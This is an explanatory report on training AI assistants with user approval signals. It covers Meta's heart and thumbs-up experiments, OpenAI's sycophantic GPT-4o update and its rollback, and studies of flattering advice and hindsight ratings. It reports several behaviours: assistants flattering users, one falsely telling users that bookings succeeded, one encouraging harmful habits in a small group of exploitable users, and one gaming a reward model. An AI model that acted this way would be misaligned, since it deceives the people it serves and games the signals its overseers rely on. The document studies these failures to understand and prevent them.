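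Helpfulness fell, although the paper's abstract mentions only a need to balance objectives. Han and colleagues put the drops at 4% and 16%, but percentages don't mean much for a reward model, where only differences between scores matter. By the sigmoid rule, a gap of 0.25 points means annotators would prefer the original assistant's answer about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable loss but smaller than a 16% drop sounds.

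As a side effect, the assistant learned to say goodbye. People often add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one in the training data. Meta presumably didn't want its assistant to send people away, but the reward model gave farewells high scores. At the higher weight, the assistant sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and one user who typed gibberish got a new farewell after nearly every message. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

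The reward model was more useful for comparing finished models. Han and colleagues looked at ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained directly to get hearts, and found that the reward model's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts during live tests. They suggest using it alongside checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety to block versions that users would like less.

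Those other checks matter because the reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. It still predicted hearts fairly well after training. Its average score rose by 18% and 33% for the two trained versions, while hearts actually rose by 9.7% and 28%. So the main problem was that people give hearts for reasons other than a good answer.

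A second Meta team had similar problems with thumbs-up clicks. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team's stated goal was to increase engagement. After the public launch in July 2024, seven of eight new versions increased it in week-long tests. The largest gains were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much they used them once they had started.

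The main reward came from annotators who picked the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, but decided against using these predictions as direct rewards. Users tended to give the thumbs-up to a final answer rather than a clarifying question, so the predictor scored long answers above questions. They also clicked it at the end of conversations, where compliments and good wishes are common. Because some uses, such as romantic role-play, got a different mix of reactions from others, a predictor could be accurate based on the topic alone, regardless of the reply's quality.

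Instead, Nie and colleagues used the predictions to help rank several possible replies to each prompt, then trained the model on the best ones. This still trains the model on users' reactions, but it limits how far the model can be optimized for a thumbs-up, because it can only imitate replies that some model has already written.

Training on annotators' judgements could also make a model worse. For version 12, the reward model scored the new replies higher than the old ones 70.7% of the time on conversations from real users, but only 43.7% of the time on internal test conversations. When the company tested this version with the public, people used it slightly less than its predecessor, and it used far too many emoji. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that a model has learned to score well with the reward model without becoming more engaging.

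These checks protect engagement better than they protect users. Nie and colleagues list emoji, preachiness and positive sentiment among their measures of replies, but not sycophancy. A week is also a short time to judge a change in engagement, as Facebook's test of fewer quality terms showed.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI used feedback both to train a model and to decide whether to launch it. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the assistant much more flattering, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

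In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April 2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), described the training and testing.

According to the second post, OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. These measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's published principles for how its models should behave. The April update included changes to memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

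An example with invented numbers shows how an added reward can do this. Suppose a frank answer scores 1.0 on the main reward and 0.2 on predicted thumbs-ups, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.8. If thumbs-ups have a weight of 0.3, the frank answer wins by 1.06 to 0.94. If the weight is 0.6, the flattering answer wins by 1.18 to 1.12, even though the main reward still favors the frank one.

OpenAI called this an early assessment and said each of the changes may have contributed. The first post also describes thumbs data as one of the ways OpenAI normally teaches its models, so they weren't entirely new to its training. The case is therefore weaker evidence about thumbs-ups than Meta's experiment is about hearts, because Meta's versions differed only in the weight on hearts.

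Most of the evidence before the launch looked good. OpenAI's standard behaviour tests gave favourable results, though none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. The company also ran a small A/B test, giving some users the new model while others kept the old one. In such tests, OpenAI typically compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

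Some of OpenAI's expert testers, however, said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update based on that impression alone. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this decision as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was less reassuring than it seemed. Training had rewarded the model for answers likely to get a thumbs-up, and OpenAI then counted thumbs-ups when testing it. If people overrate flattering answers, they will do so in both training and testing, and the test will favor a flattering model. OpenAI needed a measure that flattery couldn't improve, such as a direct test of whether the model agreed with false or foolish claims.

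By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The company then changed its launch rules so that problems with personality, reliability, deception or made-up facts can block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It said it was adding tests for sycophancy, and it promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before release. In its first post, it had also promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily when using feedback.

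### What employees told The New York Times

OpenAI's posts don't mention return visits. Later that year, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported in a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, that return visits were a factor in the choice of model. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with the company's approval and others anonymously.

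By their account, engineers made many versions of the April update and chose a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, which the company then tested on users. Four employees said that one version, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI.

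The newspaper's account of the warnings is also more specific than OpenAI's. OpenAI wrote that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy during its hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal test result. But if the employees are right, people at the company had identified the actual fault before the launch.

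Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked, a firmer diagnosis than OpenAI gave in public. This may not be the whole explanation, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was also too flattering, according to chief executive Sam Altman. OpenAI kept that version because an older one would have been worse at maths, science and coding. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but they don't trace these cases specifically to the April update.

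If the report about return visits is right, users clicked thumbs-up more and also came back more, so retention didn't correct the short-term signal, whereas it did in Facebook's test of fewer quality terms. Perhaps people would have tired of the flattery after a few months, but OpenAI withdrew the model too soon for anyone to find out. Neither OpenAI nor the newspaper gives the length of the A/B test.

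Users liked the model in a test but complained about it as soon as it launched. The complaints came from the most vocal users, so the majority may still have liked it. People in a test also see only their own conversations, so someone whose business idea gets warm praise can believe they have earned it. After the launch, users could compare answers and find, for example, that the same assistant had also praised the idea of a "soggy cereal cafe". The praise meant less to them once they knew that everyone was getting it.

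### Harm aimed at a few users

A model can please users on average while treating a small number of them badly. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed how training could produce such a model, several months before the GPT-4o update. The researchers used language models to simulate the users and their feedback, then trained an assistant on the results over several rounds. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B, a small model for the time.

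The simulated conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics. In each setting, the researchers had users give good feedback to some kinds of bad answer, and the assistant soon learned to give such answers. In the booking conversations, for example, the software failed, but users couldn't see that. They gave poor feedback when the assistant mentioned an error, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

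In the most worrying experiment, only 2% of the simulated users with personal problems would reward the assistant for encouraging a harmful habit. The assistant learned to recognise these users from what they wrote and encouraged their habits, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language didn't detect the change.

An A/B test could easily miss it as well. Suppose 60% of ratings are normally positive, and the new behaviour raises this to 90% among the 2% of users it affects. If they rate answers as often as everyone else, the company would see a small improvement in the overall figure, from 60% to 60.6%.

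Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three quarters of it. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the data worked better in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the assistant from claiming success, but the assistant then began to talk users out of booking, which was harder to detect.

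The researchers designed their simulated users to be exploitable, so the results don't measure how often real people would reward such behaviour. They acknowledge that the conversations about risky decisions were unrealistic in that the simulated users had good experiences after making the harmful choice. They didn't test real users, partly for ethical reasons. The experiment does show that training can teach a model to single out a small group if its members reward bad answers and can be identified from their messages. Bigger models might be better at recognising such people, though they might also be harder to push away from their earlier safety training. The researchers found similar behaviour in models of up to 27 billion parameters, about three times the size of their main one.

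Meta's live experiment is milder, but it used real people. Saying goodbye can earn an assistant a heart without improving its answer. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that developers should optimise models for users' well-being, calls sycophancy a predictable result of rewarding short-term approval and cites OpenAI's rollback as a sign that the problem isn't rare. Meta's evidence supports this, though the weight matters. At 0.1, replies contained more goodbyes, but the researchers didn't see the assistant repeating them as it did at 0.3.

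### What developers say they optimise for

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how developers now train models on examples generated from written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, as well as on people's reactions. Human feedback is still central, however, and most of the data records what people prefer in the short term.

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do. It wrote that spending less time in ChatGPT is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. But it also said it watches whether people return each day, week or month, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI had changed how it used feedback after the rollback, but it didn't explain how.

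Return visits seem a better measure of an assistant than time spent. Someone who gets a clear explanation of their lab results in two minutes has spent little time but has a good reason to come back. A flattering assistant can also bring people back, though, as HH reportedly did.

Commercial pressure gives OpenAI another reason to care about return visits. In August 2025, it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users complained that the new model was cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. This was a business target, and their report doesn't establish that OpenAI used it as a training reward.

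Advertising could add to the pressure. On a fixed-price subscription, an extra question uses computing power but brings OpenAI no extra money. On a plan with ads, the answer gives OpenAI another place to show one. OpenAI postponed its advertising plans in December 2025 to concentrate on improving ChatGPT, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*. The next month, it announced a US test on its free plan and an $8-a-month plan.

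In the announcement, *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promised that advertisements would appear separately and wouldn't influence answers, and said, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." On its page about the tests, *การทดสอบโฆษณาใน ChatGPT*, the company called the early results encouraging in March 2026. In May it announced plans to expand to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

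OpenAI could keep both promises and still prefer a model that brings people back more often or gets them to ask more questions. Nothing in its announcement suggests it does this to sell advertisements. But the promise about time doesn't cover return visits, which OpenAI had already said it watches, or thumbs-up clicks, which it has used in training. OpenAI could make a more informative promise by naming the signals it uses to train its models and to choose between them.

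Meta has been more open about its aims, at least for its AI characters. Nie and colleagues say that they optimise those models for engagement, and they publish how they measure it. The policy is therefore easier to judge, but this openness doesn't make engagement a better guide to what users want.

OpenAI also now lets users choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid" or "friendly". This choice is more deliberate than a thumbs-up. Someone who picks "friendly" has asked for a warm tone, but probably not for praise of a business plan that leaves out the rent. If OpenAI trained the friendly version on thumbs-ups from the people who chose it, they might get both the warm tone and the unwarranted praise.

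## Immediate ratings compared with later benefit

People usually rate an assistant's answer within seconds of reading it. They can judge a birthday poem that quickly because they can see the whole result, but they can't yet tell whether advice about a quarrel or which television to buy was good, because they haven't acted on it. People do act on such advice; *Tailored to you* (2026) cites research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations.

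Training on immediate ratings works well if the answers people like are also the ones that help them. In several experiments, the answers people liked weren't the ones that helped them, mainly because the assistant flattered or misled them in ways they couldn't detect at the time.

### Advice that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how often AI models side with a user. They tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models approved of the writer's actions in 51% of cases.

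The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined having written such a post and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the third, people chatted for eight turns about a conflict from their own lives. One chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other disapproved.

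The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale. All the effects were statistically significant.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
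| Would use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Approval also increased people's trust in the adviser. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those whose adviser had disapproved apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those whose adviser had approved. In the second experiment, the researchers told half the participants that a human had written the reply. People thought less of the same advice when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much.

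A company choosing between these chatbots by ratings or by intentions to return would pick the flattering one. We can be less sure that the flattery left people worse off, at least in the real conflicts. Nobody had judged who was in the right in those conflicts, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked about ambiguous situations, as they explain in a 2025 preprint with the same title and only two of the three experiments. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The researchers also measured intentions straight after the chat, so we don't know how many people later made up.

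The study also had no neutral chatbot, so part of each difference may come from the disapproving one making people doubt themselves. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, participants liked a chatbot slightly less when the researchers made it more sycophantic than an ordinary model. This is compatible with the result of the real-conflict experiment, because the flattering chatbot there was only about as approving as commercial models. People may prefer today's level of agreement to criticism without wanting more agreement. This would also be expected if companies had already tuned their models to what users like.

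Raters don't simply reward agreement, either. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human comparisons between answers. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest gaps often occurred where the user deserved agreement. A reward model trained on such data would learn something useful about when to agree, and also a slight bias towards agreeing too much.

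*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that truthfulness is among the traits people most often say they want from AI. But in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to answers that took their side.

Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so someone who picks a flattering assistant may sincerely want the truth and believe they are getting it. In that case, their choice doesn't reveal a preference for flattery, and asking them to reflect on what they want wouldn't change the choice. This may differ from the celebrity headline example, where people say they want one thing and favour another.

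### Liking and wanting over four weeks

A single session also can't show whether people will keep liking an assistant. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers varied how much the chatbot tried to form a relationship, for example by joking, claiming feelings of its own or showing interest in the user.

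The researchers controlled the model's warmth with a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to its internal calculations to push its behaviour in one direction. They multiplied the vector by a different number for each of the five versions, from −1 (the coldest and most formal) through 0 (the unaltered model) to +1 (the warmest). They estimated that a typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as this one with a multiplier of 0.28.

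The table compares the warm versions (above 0) with the cold ones (below 0). Points are on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Effect of warmth |
|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 points |
| Likeable | +5.4 points |
| Helpful | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Sad when conversations ended | +6.0 points |
| Intends to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (not significant) |
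| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (not significant) |

People rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth. They slowly tired of the warm chatbots and came to like the cold ones more, at nearly the same rate. A developer who tested the models for one day would have overestimated the long-run lead almost threefold, but would still have identified which versions people found more engaging a month later.

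Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking an experience from *wanting* it, meaning the drive to continue or repeat it. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt when conversations ended. Their sadness rose by about 2 points a week on average, and faster with warmer chatbots. Much of the rise, though, came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. People also felt less understood by the chatbots as the weeks went on, especially by the warmer ones.

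Waiting a month therefore doesn't make every measure more trustworthy. A developer who surveyed users after four weeks would see the warm versions' advantage shrinking in ratings of how engaging the chatbot was, but growing in ratings of how much users would miss it, with no improvement in anyone's health to justify the growth. Retention may well behave more like the ratings of how much users would miss the chatbot.

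The result for emotional health was null, and its confidence interval (−0.05 to 0.05 SD) excludes all but very small effects. The warm chatbots improved people's mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points, but this benefit faded too. People randomly assigned to discuss personal matters rather than politics ended up with slightly worse emotional health (−0.06 SD), even though they had found their first conversations more engaging. Giving the chatbot a memory of earlier chats made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found it.

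Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants showed signs of forming a dependency, because they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. That figure is hard to interpret by itself, since about a quarter of people would show this pattern by chance if both trends were pure noise. The comparison between versions is more useful. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, about one more showed the pattern. For warm chatbots and personal conversations combined, it was one more for every 11 people.

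A four-week trial by OpenAI and MIT also found little effect from the type of chatbot. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation with ChatGPT, then measured outcomes such as loneliness and time spent with other people. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or about 11 per person per day.

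The first version of the paper reported some differences between these conditions, but *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) notes that the updated report found no significant ones. People who chose to use the chatbot more did have worse outcomes. OpenAI's companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), also links very high use to signs of dependence.

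People chose how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have had more reason to talk to it. Either way, a company that treated heavy use as a sign of satisfaction would learn most from the users who were doing worst.

### Showing raters how things turned out

If the trouble with immediate ratings is that people can't foresee the result, a developer could show them a result first. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, did this with simulated outcomes. Their main example is a shopping assistant, trained as follows:

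1. A language model plays a customer who needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. There are three products, and only the assistant can see their full specifications.
2. The customer asks the assistant questions, then buys one product or none.
3. A language model simulates what happens next. The customer might unpack the television and find that it isn't 8K.
4. The customer compares this experience with one from another assistant and says which was better. Training then uses these comparisons in the ordinary way.

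For comparison, the researchers trained other assistants on the same task without step 3, so the customer judged the service before learning anything about the product. In one test, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate ratings claimed two did, whereas the one trained with hindsight said none did.

Immediate ratings reward the lie because the customer gives them before seeing the outcome. Suppose a television is worth 1 to the customer if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. A customer who thinks there is a 30% chance that it does expects a value of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. If the assistant's false claim raises that estimate to 90%, the customer expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 and rates the service highly. But the television doesn't have 8K, so it is still worth −1. Once the customer has seen this, the false claim no longer raises the rating.

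Liang and colleagues scored the customer's real benefit similarly. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price at which the customer could have met their need, divided by the price they paid. Someone who paid $1,875 when the cheapest suitable set cost $1,500 would score 0.8.

The researchers then tested two finished assistants on 200 real people, each with a shopping requirement to meet. Participants rated the service after deciding what to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the service again and chose whether to keep the product.

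| Outcome | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

At first, people rated the two assistants almost identically, although one frequently misled them. An A/B test based on those ratings would not have revealed the problem. When people rated the assistants again, the ratings were more than a point apart.

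This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can fail, but the task suited the method unusually well. Participants had a single clear requirement, nobody spent their own money on a television, and the "later" rating came in the same session. Participants who didn't buy anything also got no further information in hindsight, so an assistant that wrongly talked customers out of a good purchase might never be rated badly for it.

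### When the simulated outcome is wrong

A simulator will sometimes wrongly predict what happens next. Liang and colleagues argue that these mistakes matter less if they don't depend on what the assistant told the user. For example, if the simulator gets a television's resolution wrong at random, some advice will get the wrong rating. This slows learning but doesn't reward the assistant for lying.

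They tested this by replacing the large model that simulated outcomes with the assistant's own small model, which was less accurate. The average benefit to simulated customers fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 with immediate ratings.

The protection disappears if the simulator treats the assistant's false claims as true. For example, if its input includes the whole conversation, with the false claim about 8K, it might describe a customer enjoying an 8K picture, and the lie would again earn a good rating. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's input so that it has to rely on other information.

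A consistent mistake in the simulator could also do damage without any lying. If the simulator assumed that expensive televisions always last longer, the assistant would learn to recommend expensive televisions. A developer can catch some mistakes about products by checking their specifications, but has no similar reference for a user's quarrel with a sister. The simulator would have to guess how the sister would take an apology, and if it shared the usual tendency to side with the user, it might predict that the user would be happier not apologising. Liang and colleagues tested only shopping, restaurants and online courses, and acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect would need more elaborate simulations.

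### Asking people again later

Instead of using simulation, researchers can ask users to rate a conversation again later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that does this. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT about summer destinations rates the conversation when it ends. If a booking confirmation later arrives in their email, the extension asks whether they would now rate the advice differently.

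Eight people used the extension for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, but participants rated only 71 of them (39%) a second time. Trust ratings changed significantly (P = 0.045), mostly downwards, which participants attributed to checking other sources or reconsidering their options. However, participants rated six qualities, so one significant result could easily be due to chance. The study provides stronger evidence that delayed ratings are hard to collect than that they differ from immediate ones.

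As with the warm chatbots, the first ratings in a larger experiment exaggerated the chatbot's lead, which shrank but didn't disappear. In *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026), about 320 people set goals with a chatbot, with a questionnaire or with neither. When asked straight away how likely they were to recommend the experience, chatbot users scored 0.86 SD higher than the control group. Two weeks later, the difference was 0.32 SD.

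Sometimes a user's later judgement appears within the same conversation. *Who's in Charge?* analysed thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks on conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users rated these conversations more positively than average. Ratings were lower when there were signs that the user's values or actions had already been distorted, and users often expressed regret in those conversations. This fits the idea that people rate bad advice differently once they have seen its consequences. However, each click covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

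Delayed ratings also depend partly on luck, since even a sensible investment can lose money and a careless decision often does no harm. Suppose good career advice leads to a satisfied user 60% of the time and mediocre advice 50% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a company would need around 390 delayed ratings for each version of its assistant. If only 39% of conversations produced a delayed rating, it would need about 1,000 conversations per version.

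That is very few for a service with hundreds of millions of users, so luck doesn't make it much harder to compare finished models. Luck is a bigger problem in training, where the developer wants to know which of two answers was better and may have only one outcome to go on. Still, luck averages out over many ratings. If users systematically overrate flattery, collecting more of their immediate ratings won't correct the error.

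Averaging doesn't correct for who replies to a follow-up survey. People whose holiday went badly may be keener to answer, or may have stopped using the assistant. It is also hard to know how much the assistant contributed when the user consulted two friends and a guidebook as well.

Hindsight can mislead people too. If an assistant assures someone that they were right in a disagreement with their sister, they may never apologise, and may conclude six months later that she was as unreasonable as the assistant implied. They would still rate the advice highly, because they never saw what an apology would have done. People may be less likely to recognise bad advice about a relationship than a bad purchase, such as a disappointing television.

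### What people can judge at once

Users can tell immediately whether an answer was clear, whether it addressed their question and whether its tone grated, so there is little reason to delay ratings of many such qualities. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly between warm and cold chatbots, and that didn't change over the month. Participants also rated the warmest version lower from the start, so immediate ratings gave some protection against an overly friendly assistant.

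Immediate ratings can also indicate later benefit. In Liang and colleagues' study of real people, first ratings correlated significantly with how much customers actually benefited for the assistant trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate ratings. People could judge the service reasonably well when the assistant was mostly honest, but much less well once training had taught it to look good. As with the GPT-4o update, ratings are a poor check on an assistant already trained on them.

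Specific questions help separate what users know from what they are guessing. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), 77% of patients who used an AI tool before seeing a doctor said they felt prepared, compared with 57% of the control group. They were also more satisfied, but not significantly more likely to say they would use it again. Patients are the best judges of whether they feel prepared, but they can judge better after the appointment whether they asked the doctor the right questions. The researchers sent a second survey after 14 days.

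Ratings of an answer's quality can depend on things unrelated to its content. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that people rated answers lower when the text appeared all at once than when the same text appeared gradually. Extra waiting while they watched an answer being written had no detectable effect on their votes, but long waits made them less likely to ask another question.

A quicker option, which takes a minute instead of a month, is to ask raters to think ahead. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), people ranked the same pieces of advice twice, once after a prompt to think about the future. Such a prompt might help someone notice that a comforting answer contains no plan. But raters are still predicting the outcome from what the assistant has told them, so if it wrongly said that a television was 8K, thinking harder about the future won't reveal the error.

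## Which feed results carry over to assistants

The main published tests of AI assistants lasted about a month at most, while some feed companies have followed users for years. Assistant developers therefore have good reason to draw on feed research, if preference signals fail in similar ways in both settings.

The table compares the main cases. "Use" covers activity, time spent and return visits. "Approval" covers ratings, survey answers, and the hearts and thumbs-ups that people give an assistant.

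| Case | Who set the objective | What researchers measured | Over what time | Did use and approval agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date order on Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Researchers | Time spent, political views | 3 months | Use fell; approval unknown |
| Ranking switched on at X, 2023 | X | Engagement, opinions, follows | 7 weeks | Use rose; approval unknown |
| Survey about single tweets, 2023 | Twitter, then users | Wish to see more like it | Moments after reading | Slightly overall, but not for political tweets |
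| Less toxic feed on Bluesky, 2024 | Researchers | Enjoyment, beliefs about other users | 8 weeks | Enjoyment rose after the election; the rules required regular use |
| Articles matched to ideals | Readers | Choices, feeling better off | One session | No: fewer people chose the article, but readers felt better off |
| Self-written feeds (Bonsai) | Users | Satisfaction, relevance | About 12 days | Mostly: disappointed users stopped or started again |
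| Training on hearts | Meta | Hearts, helpfulness scores | Not given | Hearts rose, but helpfulness fell |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | OpenAI | Thumbs-ups, reportedly return visits | Not given | Yes, until complaints after the launch |
| Advice about personal conflicts | Researchers | Ratings, intention to return | One session | Yes: both favoured flattery |
| Warm and cold chatbots | Researchers | Ratings, attachment, health | 4 weeks | Less over time: the warm versions' lead in ratings shrank as attachment grew |
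| Shopping assistants | Researchers | Ratings before and after the outcome | One session | Use unknown; approval of the misleading one collapsed |

On feeds, people's behavior often differed from their stated preferences. With assistants, use and approval were more likely to match each other but not what helped the user. Asking users about single posts can therefore improve a feed, but asking them about single answers would not have exposed the flattering advice.

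### Why longer use can mean more or less value

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, explains how a company that wants its users to be happy can still misread their behaviour. In the paper's model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the researchers treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones.

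The reflective self decides whether to open the app. The user then reads one post at a time. If a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without deciding anything. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *Value* (v) is the average benefit the reflective self gets from a post while it is still interested.
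- *Span* (q) is the chance, after each post, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *Moreishness* (p) is the chance that a post draws the impulsive self on to the next, as a potato chip does.
- The *outside option* (W) is what the user could have gained by doing something else in the time it takes to read one post.

The expected length and net value of a visit are then:

posts per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

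net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the posts the reflective self wanted. The second covers posts the user scrolls through after they've had enough, each of which wastes W. If the net value is negative, the user doesn't open the app.

The table applies the formulas to invented numbers, with W = 1.

| Feed | v | q | p | Posts per visit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
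| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| More moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Padded | 1.25 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 2 |

All three changes lengthen the average visit from five posts to eight. One makes the visit more valuable, and the other two cut its value by more than half. A company that measures only visit length can't tell the three changes apart.

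If the company keeps making the posts more moreish, visits grow to ten posts when p reaches about 0.83. At that point the user gains nothing from a visit, and any further increase makes them quit. The company would see steady growth and then a sudden departure. Facebook's test of fewer quality terms looked a little like this, although users in the model judge the feed correctly from the start rather than after two years.

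Padding may be the more familiar problem with assistants. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. An assistant pads in the same way when it takes eight messages to fix a spreadsheet it could have fixed in one.

To tell good growth from bad, a designer needs to observe more than the length of visits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several measures:

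- *Surveys after a visit.* If changes that increase use tend to lower satisfaction, the company should rely less on use.
- *Regretted time.* The company can ask people how long they wanted to stay and compare this with how long they stayed. The gap indicates moreishness.
- *The number of users.* Longer visits from fewer people are a warning sign.
- *Breaks.* If many people leave when the app suggests a break, impulse was probably keeping them there.
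- *Autoplay.* If playing the next video automatically increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

Regretted time is a bad target because someone who never opens the app has none. Surveys can also mislead. In the moreish feed above, visits of one, eight and twenty posts are worth 1, 1.7 and 5.2 on average, since people who stay long are often still interested. A company that compared only long visits with short ones would see no problem. It would have to compare the moreish feed with the original to see that the average value of a visit had fallen from 5 to 2.

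Surveys produce far less data than behaviour does, so the paper recommends using surveys to learn where behaviour is a reliable guide. Morewedge and colleagues similarly propose comparing stated and revealed preferences to find where they overlap.

The model fits companion chatbots fairly well, because people can want more of a conversation than they think is good for them. It fits flattery less well, because it assumes that people can, on reflection, accurately estimate what a visit is worth, and someone who mistakes flattery for an honest opinion overestimates it. They would report that the conversation was satisfying and that they regretted none of the time, and they would come back the next day. Most of the proposed measures detect temptation, and all of them could miss a user who has been misled.

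### How much immediate approval should count

Later ratings can detect some of what a satisfied user misses, but they help only if they get enough weight. Suppose 60% of users approve of a candid answer straight away and 65% approve a month later. A flattering answer gets 70% at first and 45% later. (All four numbers are invented.) If the developer gives immediate approval a weight of w and later approval a weight of 1 − w, the scores are:

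candid = 0.60w + 0.65(1 − w) = 0.65 − 0.05w

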